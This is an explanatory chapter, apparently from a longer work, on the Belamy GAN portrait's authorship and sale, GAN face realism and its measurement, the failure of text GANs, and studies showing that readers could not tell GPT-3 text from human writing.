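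Barrat had told Bailey before the sale that the missing credit did not bother him much. He was more bothered that an "uninspired low-res GAN generation" was getting the publicity while artists such as Helena Sarin, who trains networks to extend her own hand-drawn sketches, were doing more original work.

### Who might be credited

| Candidate | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Obvious | Chose portraits as the subject, cleaned the collection, trained the network (by its own account), then picked, enlarged, printed, signed and promoted the picture |
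| Robbie Barrat | Wrote the scraper and published working portrait code and trained networks a year earlier |
| Ian Goodfellow and colleagues | Invented the GAN and wrote the formula used as the signature |
| Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala | Designed the DCGAN |
| The painters | Made the portraits that the network learned to imitate |
| The software | Computed the image, but did not choose the subject, the training pictures or the output to keep |

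The German artist Mario Klingemann, who works with GANs himself, would not give Goodfellow a share of the credit. He told Bailey that a GAN is a production tool, like a brush or Photoshop, and that Barrat had done "two thirds" of the work by assembling the data and training a model. That fraction is clearly a rough guess, since another reporter quoted him that same week as saying that Barrat had arguably done 90 per cent.

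McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, accept both the creator of the software and the person who trains it and adjusts its settings as authors. They add that neither artists nor the public broadly accept AI systems as authors. *Pathway to Future Symbiotic Creativity* (2022) treats the Belamy quarrel as a dispute about ownership rather than authorship, since ownership is more directly linked to money. Neither Barrat nor the inventors of the GAN and DCGAN received any money.

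### An experiment on credit

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* to study how the public divides the credit, and whether talk of a machine artist changes the division. They wrote short stories, modelled on the Belamy case, about a picture made with an AI system called ELIZA. The stories had four human roles: the "artist" trains the algorithm, the "curator" selects the final picture and takes it to auction, the "technologist" creates the learning algorithm, and the "crowd" makes the images it learns from. Mechanical Turk workers read a story and rated how responsible each party was for the outcome. The reported statistics imply roughly 130 participants in the first study and 320 in the second.

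Participants in the first study all read about the same process, but they were randomly given one of two endings. Either the picture was a success and sold at a prestigious auction house, or it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants also answered four questions about how human-like they found the AI. Those who scored above the median gave the AI an average responsibility score of 4.75, against 3.03 for those below it. The link was much stronger when the story ended with a fine (a correlation of 0.50) than when it ended with a sale (0.21, which could be chance). The first study is therefore weak evidence for an outcome like Edmond's.

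A correlation also doesn't show which factor influences the other, so the second study varied the description. Half the participants read about a tool used by a human artist, and the other half read about an AI artist that acted on its own. The second description led people to see the AI as more human-like, and to hold the AI and the technologist more responsible and the human artist less. The shifts were modest, about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when converted from the reported statistics, and didn't clearly depend on how the story ended.

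Participants also divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the four humans. The wording had a larger effect here. Describing the AI as an agent lowered the artist's share by about 0.6 standard deviations and raised the technologist's by about 0.5, but the overall ranking stayed the same, with the artist first, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

Epstein and colleagues had expected that a human-like AI might take responsibility away from everyone. Instead, credit shifted from the person who used the system to the person who built it. If that carries over to the Belamy sale, Obvious's motto weakened the group's claim to be the artist, even as it drew attention to the picture. The comparison is loose, though, because Obvious acted as curator and, by its own account, as artist, while Barrat had done some of the work of both artist and technologist.

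The experiment also cannot show whether the effect came from what the AI did or from the language used to describe it, because the "agent" story changed both. The results concern what people think, so they cannot settle who deserves credit or whether software can be an agent. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* later reported an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, which likewise found that credit depends on the person's link to the system. Participants generally gave users more credit for good text when the language model had been fine-tuned on the users' own earlier writing than when it was a standard model.

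### What the price measured

Christie's called the auction a test of whether the market saw a future in AI art. It was a poor test of creativity, because an auction price depends on the two highest bidders and does not show how much of their interest was in the picture rather than the story around it.

White's experiment comes close to separating them. Anyone could download Barrat's network and produce nearly identical portraits for free, so the look of the image cannot explain the $432,500 price. But those copies would not have been the first AI work offered by a major auction house. Bailey strongly preferred the work of at least 20 other AI artists, yet he said before the sale that he would bid aggressively on the portrait if he could afford it, because the press coverage had become part of its history. He expected it to sell for at least triple the estimate.

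People who judged the picture on its merits were often scathing. A critic in The Art Newspaper called it profoundly conservative and "an epically dumb work of art". More substantial work had sold for far less. Harold Cohen, a trained painter, spent most of his working life on a program that drew and painted, but McCormack and colleagues note that his works typically sold for less than 1% of Edmond's price.

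Boden's three criteria for creativity are novelty, surprise and value. The price is relevant only to value, and it shows only that at least two people valued owning this canvas. The novelty and surprise came mostly from the sale, because Barrat's network had been generating similar faces for a year.

Christie's has since changed how it presents such work. In 2025 it held its first sale devoted to AI art, with 34 works, and described the theme as "human agency in the age of AI" (Herrington, 2025, *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction*). More than 6,000 artists signed an open letter asking Christie's to cancel the sale. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) argues that the sale used the traditional trappings of high art to give the genre standing, much as Obvious had done with a gilded frame.

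### The law on machine authors

US copyright law does not recognise an algorithm as the author of a picture, even one signed with its formula. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his program, the Creativity Machine, as sole author, and the Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court reasoned that the Act assumes authors can own property, die, leave heirs and form intentions, and that it treats machines as tools. It did not consider whether Thaler was the author, because he had raised that argument too late. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The ruling stands, but the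 law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the Court may still take up the question in another case. People who work with AI can hold copyright if they determined enough of the expressive elements, for example by creatively arranging or modifying the output, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). Providing prompts alone is not enough. PYMNTS reported in 2026 that the Office has also refused people who claimed a human contribution to pictures from the image generator Midjourney. By this standard, Obvious would probably have a better claim to the arrangement of the Belamy family tree than to Edmond's face.

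## GAN faces and GAN sentences: realism without variety

The art collective Obvious could not afford the computing power for the sharper GANs of 2018. These newer GANs soon generated faces that people could not tell from photographs, but GANs trained to write produced worse sentences than an ordinary language model. In both images and text, a system's output becomes more convincing if it leaves out unusual cases, and someone who judges one face or sentence at a time cannot see that anything is missing.

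### How StyleGAN makes a face

StyleGAN, which Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chip maker Nvidia introduced in December 2018, kept the contest between two networks but redesigned the generator. In a DCGAN, the random numbers enter only at the first layer and determine everything from the tilt of the head to the texture of the skin. StyleGAN first converts the random numbers into an intermediate code, then feeds this code into every layer. The early, low-resolution layers set the pose and the shape of the face, later layers set the features and hairstyle, and the last layers set the colours and fine texture. Extra random noise at each layer places details such as individual hairs. The team trained the network on FFHQ, its new collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr, each 1,024 pixels square.

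Users of StyleGAN can also give up variety for quality after training, with a method called the truncation trick. It moves the intermediate code $w$ of each face towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

When $\psi$ is 1, nothing changes, and when it is 0, every face has the average code. At 0.7, each code keeps 70% of its distance from the average. The training collection contains many faces near the average and few far from it, so the network makes fewer mistakes near the average, but the faces there also look more alike.

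A GAN can also lose variety by accident, through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of item in the training data. Suppose a GAN is learning to make handwritten digits, and its 1s become convincing before its 8s do. Training adjusts the generator to raise each fake's score separately, so making more 1s is an easy way to improve. If 1s make up half the fakes but only a tenth of the real digits, the best possible discriminator gives even a flawless 1 only a 1/6 probability of being real. That should push the generator back towards the other digits, and no digit would be missing at the equilibrium that Goodfellow and colleagues described. In practice, the generator may switch to 7s until the discriminator gives those low scores too, and never cover all ten digits.

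### Two measures of the same faces

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tested how often people mistook GAN pictures for photographs. They drew the fakes at random from each network's output instead of picking good ones. To qualify, workers on Mechanical Turk had to identify at least 65% of both the real and the fake pictures correctly in a test. For each network, 30 of them then judged 50 real and 50 fake pictures with no time limit. The workers knew that half the pictures were fake and earned two cents for each correct answer. The score is the percentage of wrong answers, so 50% is chance level.

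Full-size StyleGAN faces scored 19.0% without truncation and 27.6% with $\psi$ at 0.7. A second version of the test flashed each picture for a fraction of a second and adjusted the time based on the person's accuracy. People needed 241 milliseconds to reliably recognise the untruncated faces as fake and 363 milliseconds for the truncated ones. The network was the same in both cases, so reducing the variety of its faces was enough to make them more convincing.

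These workers still got nearly three quarters of the truncated faces and photographs right, but they could not when the pictures were only 64 pixels wide, a size that hides many flaws. At that size, StyleGAN with truncation scored 50.7%, and people called 62% of the fakes and 61% of the photographs real. Faces are also an unusually easy subject for a GAN. People took about 20% of the lemons made by BigGAN, another network from 2018, for real photographs, but only 2–3% of its baseball players.

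Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their results agreed with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a widely used automatic measure that compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. A network called Inception, which its developers had trained to recognise objects in photographs, converts every picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The FID then compares the averages and the spread of these numbers in the two sets:

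$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the real and the generated pictures, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are tables of how much each number varies and how much each pair varies together, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up a table's diagonal. A lower value is better, and zero means the averages and tables are identical.

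With only one number per picture, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose this number averages 10 in both sets, with a standard deviation of 3 among the real pictures and 1 among the generated ones. The FID is then $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. Almost every generated picture has a value common among real pictures, so none looks wrong on its own, but the FID is above zero because the set as a whole is too uniform.

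Truncation made StyleGAN's faces fool people more often but worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Zhou and colleagues note weaknesses in FID, which can be altered by changes too small for people to see and depends on a network trained on photographs of objects. Across their six sets of GAN faces, they found almost no correlation between FID and human errors. The small StyleGAN faces that fooled people most often had by far the worst FID, 131.7. Six sets are too few to establish how closely the two measures are related in general, but they show that a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

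### Faces that look more human than photographs

Three years later, people did no better than chance at telling full-size synthetic faces from real ones. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) describes a test with 400 faces from StyleGAN2, the next version of the network, and 400 photographs that matched them in age, sex, race and general appearance. The 315 paid participants who judged whether faces were real were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who first learned about common flaws and then received feedback after every answer, were right 59.0% of the time.

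The GANs had improved since 2019, but the difference from HYPE also comes partly from the study design. Nightingale and Farid removed synthetic faces with obvious flaws, while Zhou and colleagues sampled theirs at random. Nightingale and Farid also didn't require participants to pass a qualifying test. Removing flawed faces makes the test more like real deception, because anyone setting up a false profile can pick a good face. Before the 2020 US elections, a 17-year-old invented a candidate for Congress and used a GAN face as the profile picture, and Twitter verified the account.

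In a third experiment, 223 participants each rated how trustworthy 128 faces looked, from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), according to Scientific American. The synthetic faces scored higher on average than the real ones. These ratings measure first impressions of a picture, and people may be more careful when deciding whether to send money to someone using it.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) separated Nightingale and Farid's results by race and found a systematic error behind the overall accuracy of 48.2%, which is close to chance. People had judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White photographs. For the other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. People were therefore right about 41% of the time with White faces and about 50% with the rest. Miller and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the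 training images, about 69% of which were of White faces.

They then ran a new experiment with only the White faces, in which 124 White Americans each judged 50 synthetic faces and 50 photographs, either all of men or all of women. The participants called 65.9% of the synthetic faces human, compared with 51.1% of the photographs. The three faces most often judged human were all synthetic. Miller and colleagues call this effect hyperrealism. As with Elgammal's pictures and the paintings from Art Basel, people responded to a real difference between the two sets but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The people who made the most mistakes with synthetic faces were also the most confident.

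Hyperrealism does not extend to every generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 photographs of real faces and 20 faces generated by Adobe Firefly. Firefly is a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. People were right 65.48% of the time, and their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They had first seen labelled examples of both kinds of face, which may have helped. Only about a quarter of the faces were White, the group in which Miller and colleagues had found hyperrealism.

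### Whether averageness explains the mistake

Miller and colleagues based their explanation on face-space, a theory in which each face is a point, the average face lies at the centre and distinctive faces lie further out. They proposed that a GAN produces too many faces near the centre, and that people take these for human because average faces seem familiar. In a second experiment, with 610 people, they identified several visible qualities that distinguished GAN faces from human ones, including proportions, familiarity and memorability. A machine-learning program classified the faces accurately from these qualities, so people could see the evidence but had misinterpreted it.

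The first half of this explanation has good support. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average photograph of someone of the same sex and race. GAN faces were about 13% closer to that average than real faces, and diffusion faces about 11% closer. However, the more average synthetic faces were no more likely to pass for real than the less average ones. The measurement covers only the shape of the face, so averageness of skin or lighting might still matter, but the result counts against the simple explanation that people are fooled because the faces have average proportions.

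Averageness explains trust better, but only for some groups. Trust ratings rose by 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness among GAN faces of White women, but had no clear relationship with averageness among GAN faces of East Asian people.

### Training and exceptional observers

"Super-recognisers" are people who are far better than average at recognising faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can also detect synthetic faces, using StyleGAN3, a later version of the network. In one experiment, participants saw a photograph and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one. Some groups first had five minutes of training, in which they saw faces with flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then practised on 20 faces with feedback or a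 similarly short set of trials.

| Group | Correct without training | Correct with training |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants recruited online | 42% | 48% |

Only the trained super-recognisers did clearly better than chance. Untrained ordinary participants did clearly worse than chance, which means that hyperrealism persists even with a real face for comparison. Training brought them up to about chance level, so it removed the bias but left them unable to reliably tell real faces from generated ones. The training method also depends on flaws in the generated faces, which better generators and careful selection remove.

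James Dunn of UNSW Sydney and colleagues got somewhat better results with 36 super-recognisers and 89 other participants. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that people of average ability scored only slightly above chance and that some of them outperformed super-recognisers. The study, *Too good to be true*, reports that super-recognisers led a typical sample by 15% and the more motivated comparison group by 7%. Neural networks trained to identify faces placed the synthetic ones closer to the centre of face-space. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face synthetic if it lay near the centre, but the comparison group was not. A lack of variety can therefore show in a single face, although most people do not use this cue.

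### Why GANs struggled with words

An image GAN learns from the direction in which its fakes must change to score higher. This works because a pixel's brightness can change by any amount.

A sentence cannot change by a small amount, because no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Suppose the generator gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, and the program draws "cat". Raising "dog" to 41% will usually leave the drawn word, and therefore the discriminator's score, unchanged. The score jumps only when the word changes, so it provides no slope for training the generator.

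SeqGAN, which Lantao Yu and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoided this problem with reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards by trial and error. Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, describe how it works. The generator starts out as an ordinary language model and writes a sentence one word at a time. The discriminator can only judge whole sentences, so to value a word in the middle, the program completes the sentence from that point several times at random and averages the discriminator's scores. This average, $Q_t$, is the reward for word $w_t$. Training then changes the generator's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

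$$\sum_t Q_t \,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters, here the slope of the generator's log-probability for the word. This log-probability changes smoothly with the parameters, so the calculation doesn't need the slope of the word choice itself. Words with high rewards become more probable, and words with low rewards become less probable.

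SeqGAN's training signal is much poorer than an image GAN's. An image GAN learns how every pixel should change, whereas SeqGAN learns only whether a word led to good or bad scores, and those scores vary with how the sentence is randomly completed. Rewarding successful sentences also makes the generator repeat them, which encourages mode collapse.

Researchers accepted these difficulties because they suspected a flaw in ordinary training. A language model learns to predict the next word of human text, but when it writes, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch, called exposure bias, might cause errors to build up. A GAN avoids the mismatch because it trains on sentences it has written.

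### Plain language models at a lower temperature

Early papers on text GANs reported better sentences than ordinary language models produced, but most measured only quality. Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature of an ordinary language model and showed that measuring quality alone meant little.

One standard test used artificial "sentences" from a random network whose probabilities the researchers knew. The score was based on how improbable a system's sentences were under that network, so lower was better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of the later GANs scored 6.91, both better than the plain model's 9.40 at temperature 1. But the plain model scored 5.50 at temperature 0.4, and it got the best result, 4.58, at 0.001 by producing the same sequence over and over.

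Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each system at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. They also built their own GAN from the best ideas in earlier work and tried 300 combinations of its settings, six times as many as for the plain model. The plain model still gave better quality at every level of variety they compared, on both artificial sentences and news.

Their figures for news sentences show why both measures are necessary. BLEU-5 measures how much a system's sequences of up to five words overlap with real news. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much they overlap with the system's other sentences, so a high value means repetition.

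| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (overlap with real news) | Self-BLEU-5 (repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Plain language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

TextGAN had collapsed almost completely. LeakGAN was better, but the plain model beat it on both measures. SeqGAN repeated itself less than the plain model did at this temperature, but one of its sentences begins "You only certainly might not rush it down for those circumstances". BLEU is only a rough guide to quality, since the plain model scored higher than real news. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the plain model's BLEU score matched that of real news, many of the model's sentences made little sense.

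The GANs' sentences seemed better largely because they were less varied. In Caccia and colleagues' own GAN, variety dropped sharply as soon as the discriminator's training signal replaced ordinary language-model training. The best versions had trained longest as plain language models and changed least afterwards. GAN training, which was meant to correct exposure bias, seemed to do more harm than the bias itself.

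*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably. Its GAN did slightly better on one overall measure than a plain language model, the type of model GPT-3 is, but the plain model's sentences appeared more varied on another measure. The paper also likens lowering a text generator's temperature to the truncation trick for pictures, since both improve individual samples but reduce variety.

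### What a fooled reader cannot see

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) explains why human judges miss this kind of failure. A reader knows roughly what people write but not what a particular model would never write, so even a model that copied its training text would pass human evaluation.

To measure what readers miss, Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a perfect judge who knows how often people and the model use each sentence. Call these frequencies $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ for a sentence $y$. The judge sees one sentence at a time, which is equally likely to come from either source, and does best by naming the source that uses it more often. The judge is wrong whenever the sentence came from the source that uses it less, so the error rate is

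$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \min\big(p(y), q(y)\big)$$

The total variation distance is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no sentence in common:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the difference between them. Since $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1, it follows that

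$$2 \times \text{error} = 1 - \text{TV}$$

Suppose people use 100 sentences equally often, at 1% each, and a model uses only 50 of them, at 2% each. Each of the 100 frequencies then differs by one percentage point, so the total variation distance is half of 100 × 0.01, or 0.5. Twice the error is therefore 0.5, and the perfect judge is wrong 25% of the time.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the judge sees 100 sentences from people and 100 from the model, and attributes any of the 50 sentences in the model's repertoire to the model and any of the other 50 to people. The judge is wrong only about the 50 human sentences that the model also uses, and so is right about 150 out of 200.

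An ordinary reader sees only sentences that people use and has no reason to attribute any of them to a machine, so the reader scores 50%. Even if the model used just one of the 100 sentences, the reader would still score 50%, while the perfect judge would be right 99.5% of the time. Readers could notice the repetition only if they saw many of the model's sentences together.

Nobody knows the true frequency of every human sentence, so Hashimoto and colleagues devised an approximation called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). It uses two numbers for each sentence: the average of twenty Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of how typical it is, and the probability that the model would write it. On Reddit comments, the average rating closely followed how often a sentence occurred (a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of its frequency). A simple program then guesses whether a human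 or the model wrote each sentence by checking who wrote the 16 sentences with the most similar numbers. HUSE is twice the program's error rate, so a score of 1 means that the program cannot tell human sentences from the model's.

The team tested 100 human and 100 machine-written sentences for each task. Converted from HUSE scores to the percentage of correct guesses, the results for news headlines and Reddit replies were:

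| Task and temperature | Human ratings only | Ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 71% | 74% |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Reddit replies, 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Reddit replies, 0.7 | 54% | 76% |

Lowering the temperature made the machine's sentences almost indistinguishable from human ones when judged by ratings alone. Adding the model's probabilities made them easier to identify, especially the headlines. At temperature 0.7, the model would almost never have written the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a football team's president and general manager. Readers couldn't tell that from the model's own headline, which simply said that the team had sacked him.

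HUSE can show that a model is poor but not that it is good, because a judge with better information might find differences that the two numbers miss. It also requires the model's probabilities, which image GANs do not provide, so it cannot be used on StyleGAN's faces. At temperature 1, Hashimoto and colleagues found little loss of variety in any of their tasks, and concluded that human judgments are an appropriate test for text sampled that way. At lower temperatures, a model's sentences can fool more readers but vary less. Sameness also has causes other than temperature, and researchers have since found it in the ideas of much more capable language models.

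## GPT-3's news articles and readers who could not spot them, 2020 to 2021

GPT-3 is a plain language model, the type that had outperformed the text GANs. The paper that introduced it in 2020 reported that readers could hardly tell its short news articles from real ones. In 2021 a second team got a similar result with stories, local news and recipes. That team also asked readers to explain their answers, and many of the explanations were based on mistaken ideas about what machines can write.

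### OpenAI's test with news articles

OpenAI's team took the headlines and subheadings of 25 articles from early 2020 on Newser, a site that condenses other outlets' reports. None of the articles was in the training data. GPT-3 had trained on relatively little news, and when the prompt was only the first sentence of an article, it often continued with replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. The team therefore put three complete news articles in the prompt, followed by the new headline and subheading. The model wrote five versions of each article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article, about 200 words, so nobody picked the best version.

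The team did the same with seven smaller models. About 80 Americans took part for each model, and each read 25 articles, roughly half of them real. For each headline, half the group saw the real text and the other half saw the machine's. Participants chose among five answers: very likely human, more likely human, "I don't know", more likely machine and very likely machine. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know". To check that people were paying attention, the team had another group judge articles from a deliberately bad control model, which wrote without example articles and with extra randomness.

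| Model (parameters) | Accuracy | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 3.6% |
| 125 million | 76% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 7.8% |

Accuracy generally fell as the models grew, though unevenly, partly because different people judged each model. Participants spent more time on the larger models' articles, so haste does not explain their lower scores. For the largest model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 54%. That range includes chance level, and even its upper end would put the average participant only slightly above guessing. Many individuals scored below 50%.

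Earlier research had found that people detect machine text better when they see more of it. The team therefore ran a smaller test with 12 Reuters articles averaging 569 words and GPT-3 versions averaging 498. Participants answered comprehension questions and saw each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, to encourage close reading. They detected the control model's articles with 88% accuracy and GPT-3's, again, with 52%.

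### The hardest and the easiest article

Accuracy varied widely between articles. Readers did worst on GPT-3's version of "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", which they judged correctly only 12% of the time. It reads like a routine summary of a *Washington Post* report, with a vote at a church conference, a membership figure and some history. The headline and subheading given to GPT-3 supplied the main news, but the model invented the history. It wrote that a group left the church in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, which actually merged with the Methodists that year. Participants were told not to look anything up, so only someone who already knew the history could have caught the mistake.

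Only 61% of readers identified even the easiest article as machine-written. It was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's promise not to change his outfit for each awards event. In GPT-3's version, he once wore a paper bag over his head at the Golden Globes, and the television host Megyn Kelly tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind.

The GPT-3 paper lists factual errors, repetition, non sequiturs and unusual phrasing as signs of machine text, and adds that readers often miss them. Factual errors were almost inevitable because the model had no information about the events beyond the headline and subheading. Participants could not easily use this sign because they were not allowed to look things up. That rule limited the test to the text itself, but a suspicious reader at home could have done better with a search engine.

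### Stories, local news and recipes

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-3 with its predecessor, GPT-2, on stories, news articles and recipes. The human-written stories came from amateur writers on Reddit and all began "Once upon a time". The human-written news came from 15 local American newspapers, and the recipes came from a large online collection. For each kind of text, the team gathered 50 human examples and generated 50 more with each model, using a temperature of 0.7 and three human texts in the prompt. They cut every text off shortly after 100 words.

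The 780 evaluators were experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each paid $1.25 to judge five texts. They rated each text as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine, and had to explain their answer or suggest what would make the text seem more human. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. The drop was largest for stories, the most open-ended of the three kinds of text, where accuracy fell from 62% to 48%.

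Evaluators hardly agreed with one another about the GPT-3 texts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.00 and 0.05.

### What 50% accuracy can mean

When half the texts are human, accuracy depends only on the gap between two numbers. Call the share of human texts that readers label human $h$, and the share of machine texts that they label human $m$. Readers are right about $h$ of the human texts and $1-m$ of the machine texts, so

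$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - m)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - m}{2}$$

In the story results, for example, evaluators recognised 36% of GPT-3's stories as machine-written (the recall) and called the other 64% human. They called 62% of all the stories human. Since half the stories were GPT-3's, they must have called about 60% of the human stories human, because 62 is the average of 64 and 60. The gap (60 minus 64) is minus four points, so accuracy is 48%.

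Evaluators called GPT-3's stories human slightly more often than they did the human-written ones. With about 325 judgments on each side, the four-point gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. By contrast, evaluators called 44% of GPT-2's stories human, compared with about two thirds of the human-written ones.

Accuracy of 50% means that $h$ and $m$ are equal. This can happen because the texts are alike, because readers guess or call everything human, or because they follow several cues, some right and some wrong, that cancel out. Clark's evaluators labelled about two thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 groups human, although only half were. Their success with GPT-2 suggests that they were not simply guessing. OpenAI's control model supports the same conclusion, but readers can notice that a very bad model writes nonsense without knowing what to look for in fluent text.

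### The evaluators' reasons

Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations readers gave for their judgments of GPT-3 and human texts. Nearly half of the reasons (47%) concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style. Another 25% concerned content, such as whether the text made sense or contradicted itself, and the remaining 28% were beliefs about what a machine can do. GPT-3 writes grammatically and imitates style well, so readers most often based their judgments on the features it handled best.

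Evaluators also drew opposite conclusions from spelling mistakes, which some saw as a sign of a careless person and others as a sign of a bad program. One decided that a missing Oxford comma proved the author was human, because a computer would know better. Another called a text human "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about". An evaluator who read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son thought a machine could not understand such homesickness, but GPT-3 needed only training on many similar sentences to write about it.

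A small pilot study found a similar pattern among 22 Mechanical Turk workers and 11 graduate students of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The students more often mentioned repetition, factual errors and common sense, while the workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often. The most accurate participants tended to look for repetition.

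The team then tried to correct these habits by giving another 1,170 workers one of three short trainings before they judged the GPT-3 and human texts. One group read advice to watch for repetition and false statements and not to rely on grammar or style. A second group practised on three texts and saw the right answer with an explanation after each. A third practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text.

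| Machine text and training | All texts | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 58% | 62% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-3, none | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-3, written advice | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-3, three examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-3, three pairs | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% |

Only the three examples produced a statistically reliable improvement overall, and no improvement was reliable within any single kind of text. The examples did change how people read, doubling the share of reasons about content to 50%. Evaluators recognised 53% of GPT-3's stories rather than 36%. They called about 60% of the human stories human, the same share as without training, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every story.

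Clark and colleagues concluded that quick judgments by untrained workers had become a poor way to evaluate language models. They recommended training evaluators with examples, asking them to explain their judgments, and publishing the instructions they were given. They thought it would be even better to test whether a text is useful, for example by having people rate the advice a model gives.

### Cues that point the wrong way

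Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, identified the bad cues that readers follow and measured their effect on accuracy, using the short descriptions that people write about themselves on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged 7,600 descriptions, some written by people and some by language models that the team had adapted to the task. In the three main experiments, accuracy was 50–52%. Neither a cash bonus for correct answers (51.6%) nor immediate feedback (51.2%) made much difference.

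The researchers compared the features that made people suspect a machine with the features that machine texts really had:

| Feature of the description | What readers took it to suggest | What it really suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical problems | Machine | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Machine | Human |
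| First-person speech or family topics | Human | Neither |

The team had asked a separate group of 1,300 workers to look for nonsense, repetition and bad grammar in the descriptions, without asking who wrote them. These workers found 12.7% of the machine descriptions repetitive but only 7.1% of the human ones. A simple rule labelled a description as machine-written if at least one in three workers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked directly who wrote the text. The rule has a slight advantage because it pools the opinions of two or three workers, but the comparison shows that the text contained usable evidence. There was little of it, since ignoring every misleading cue would have improved people's accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

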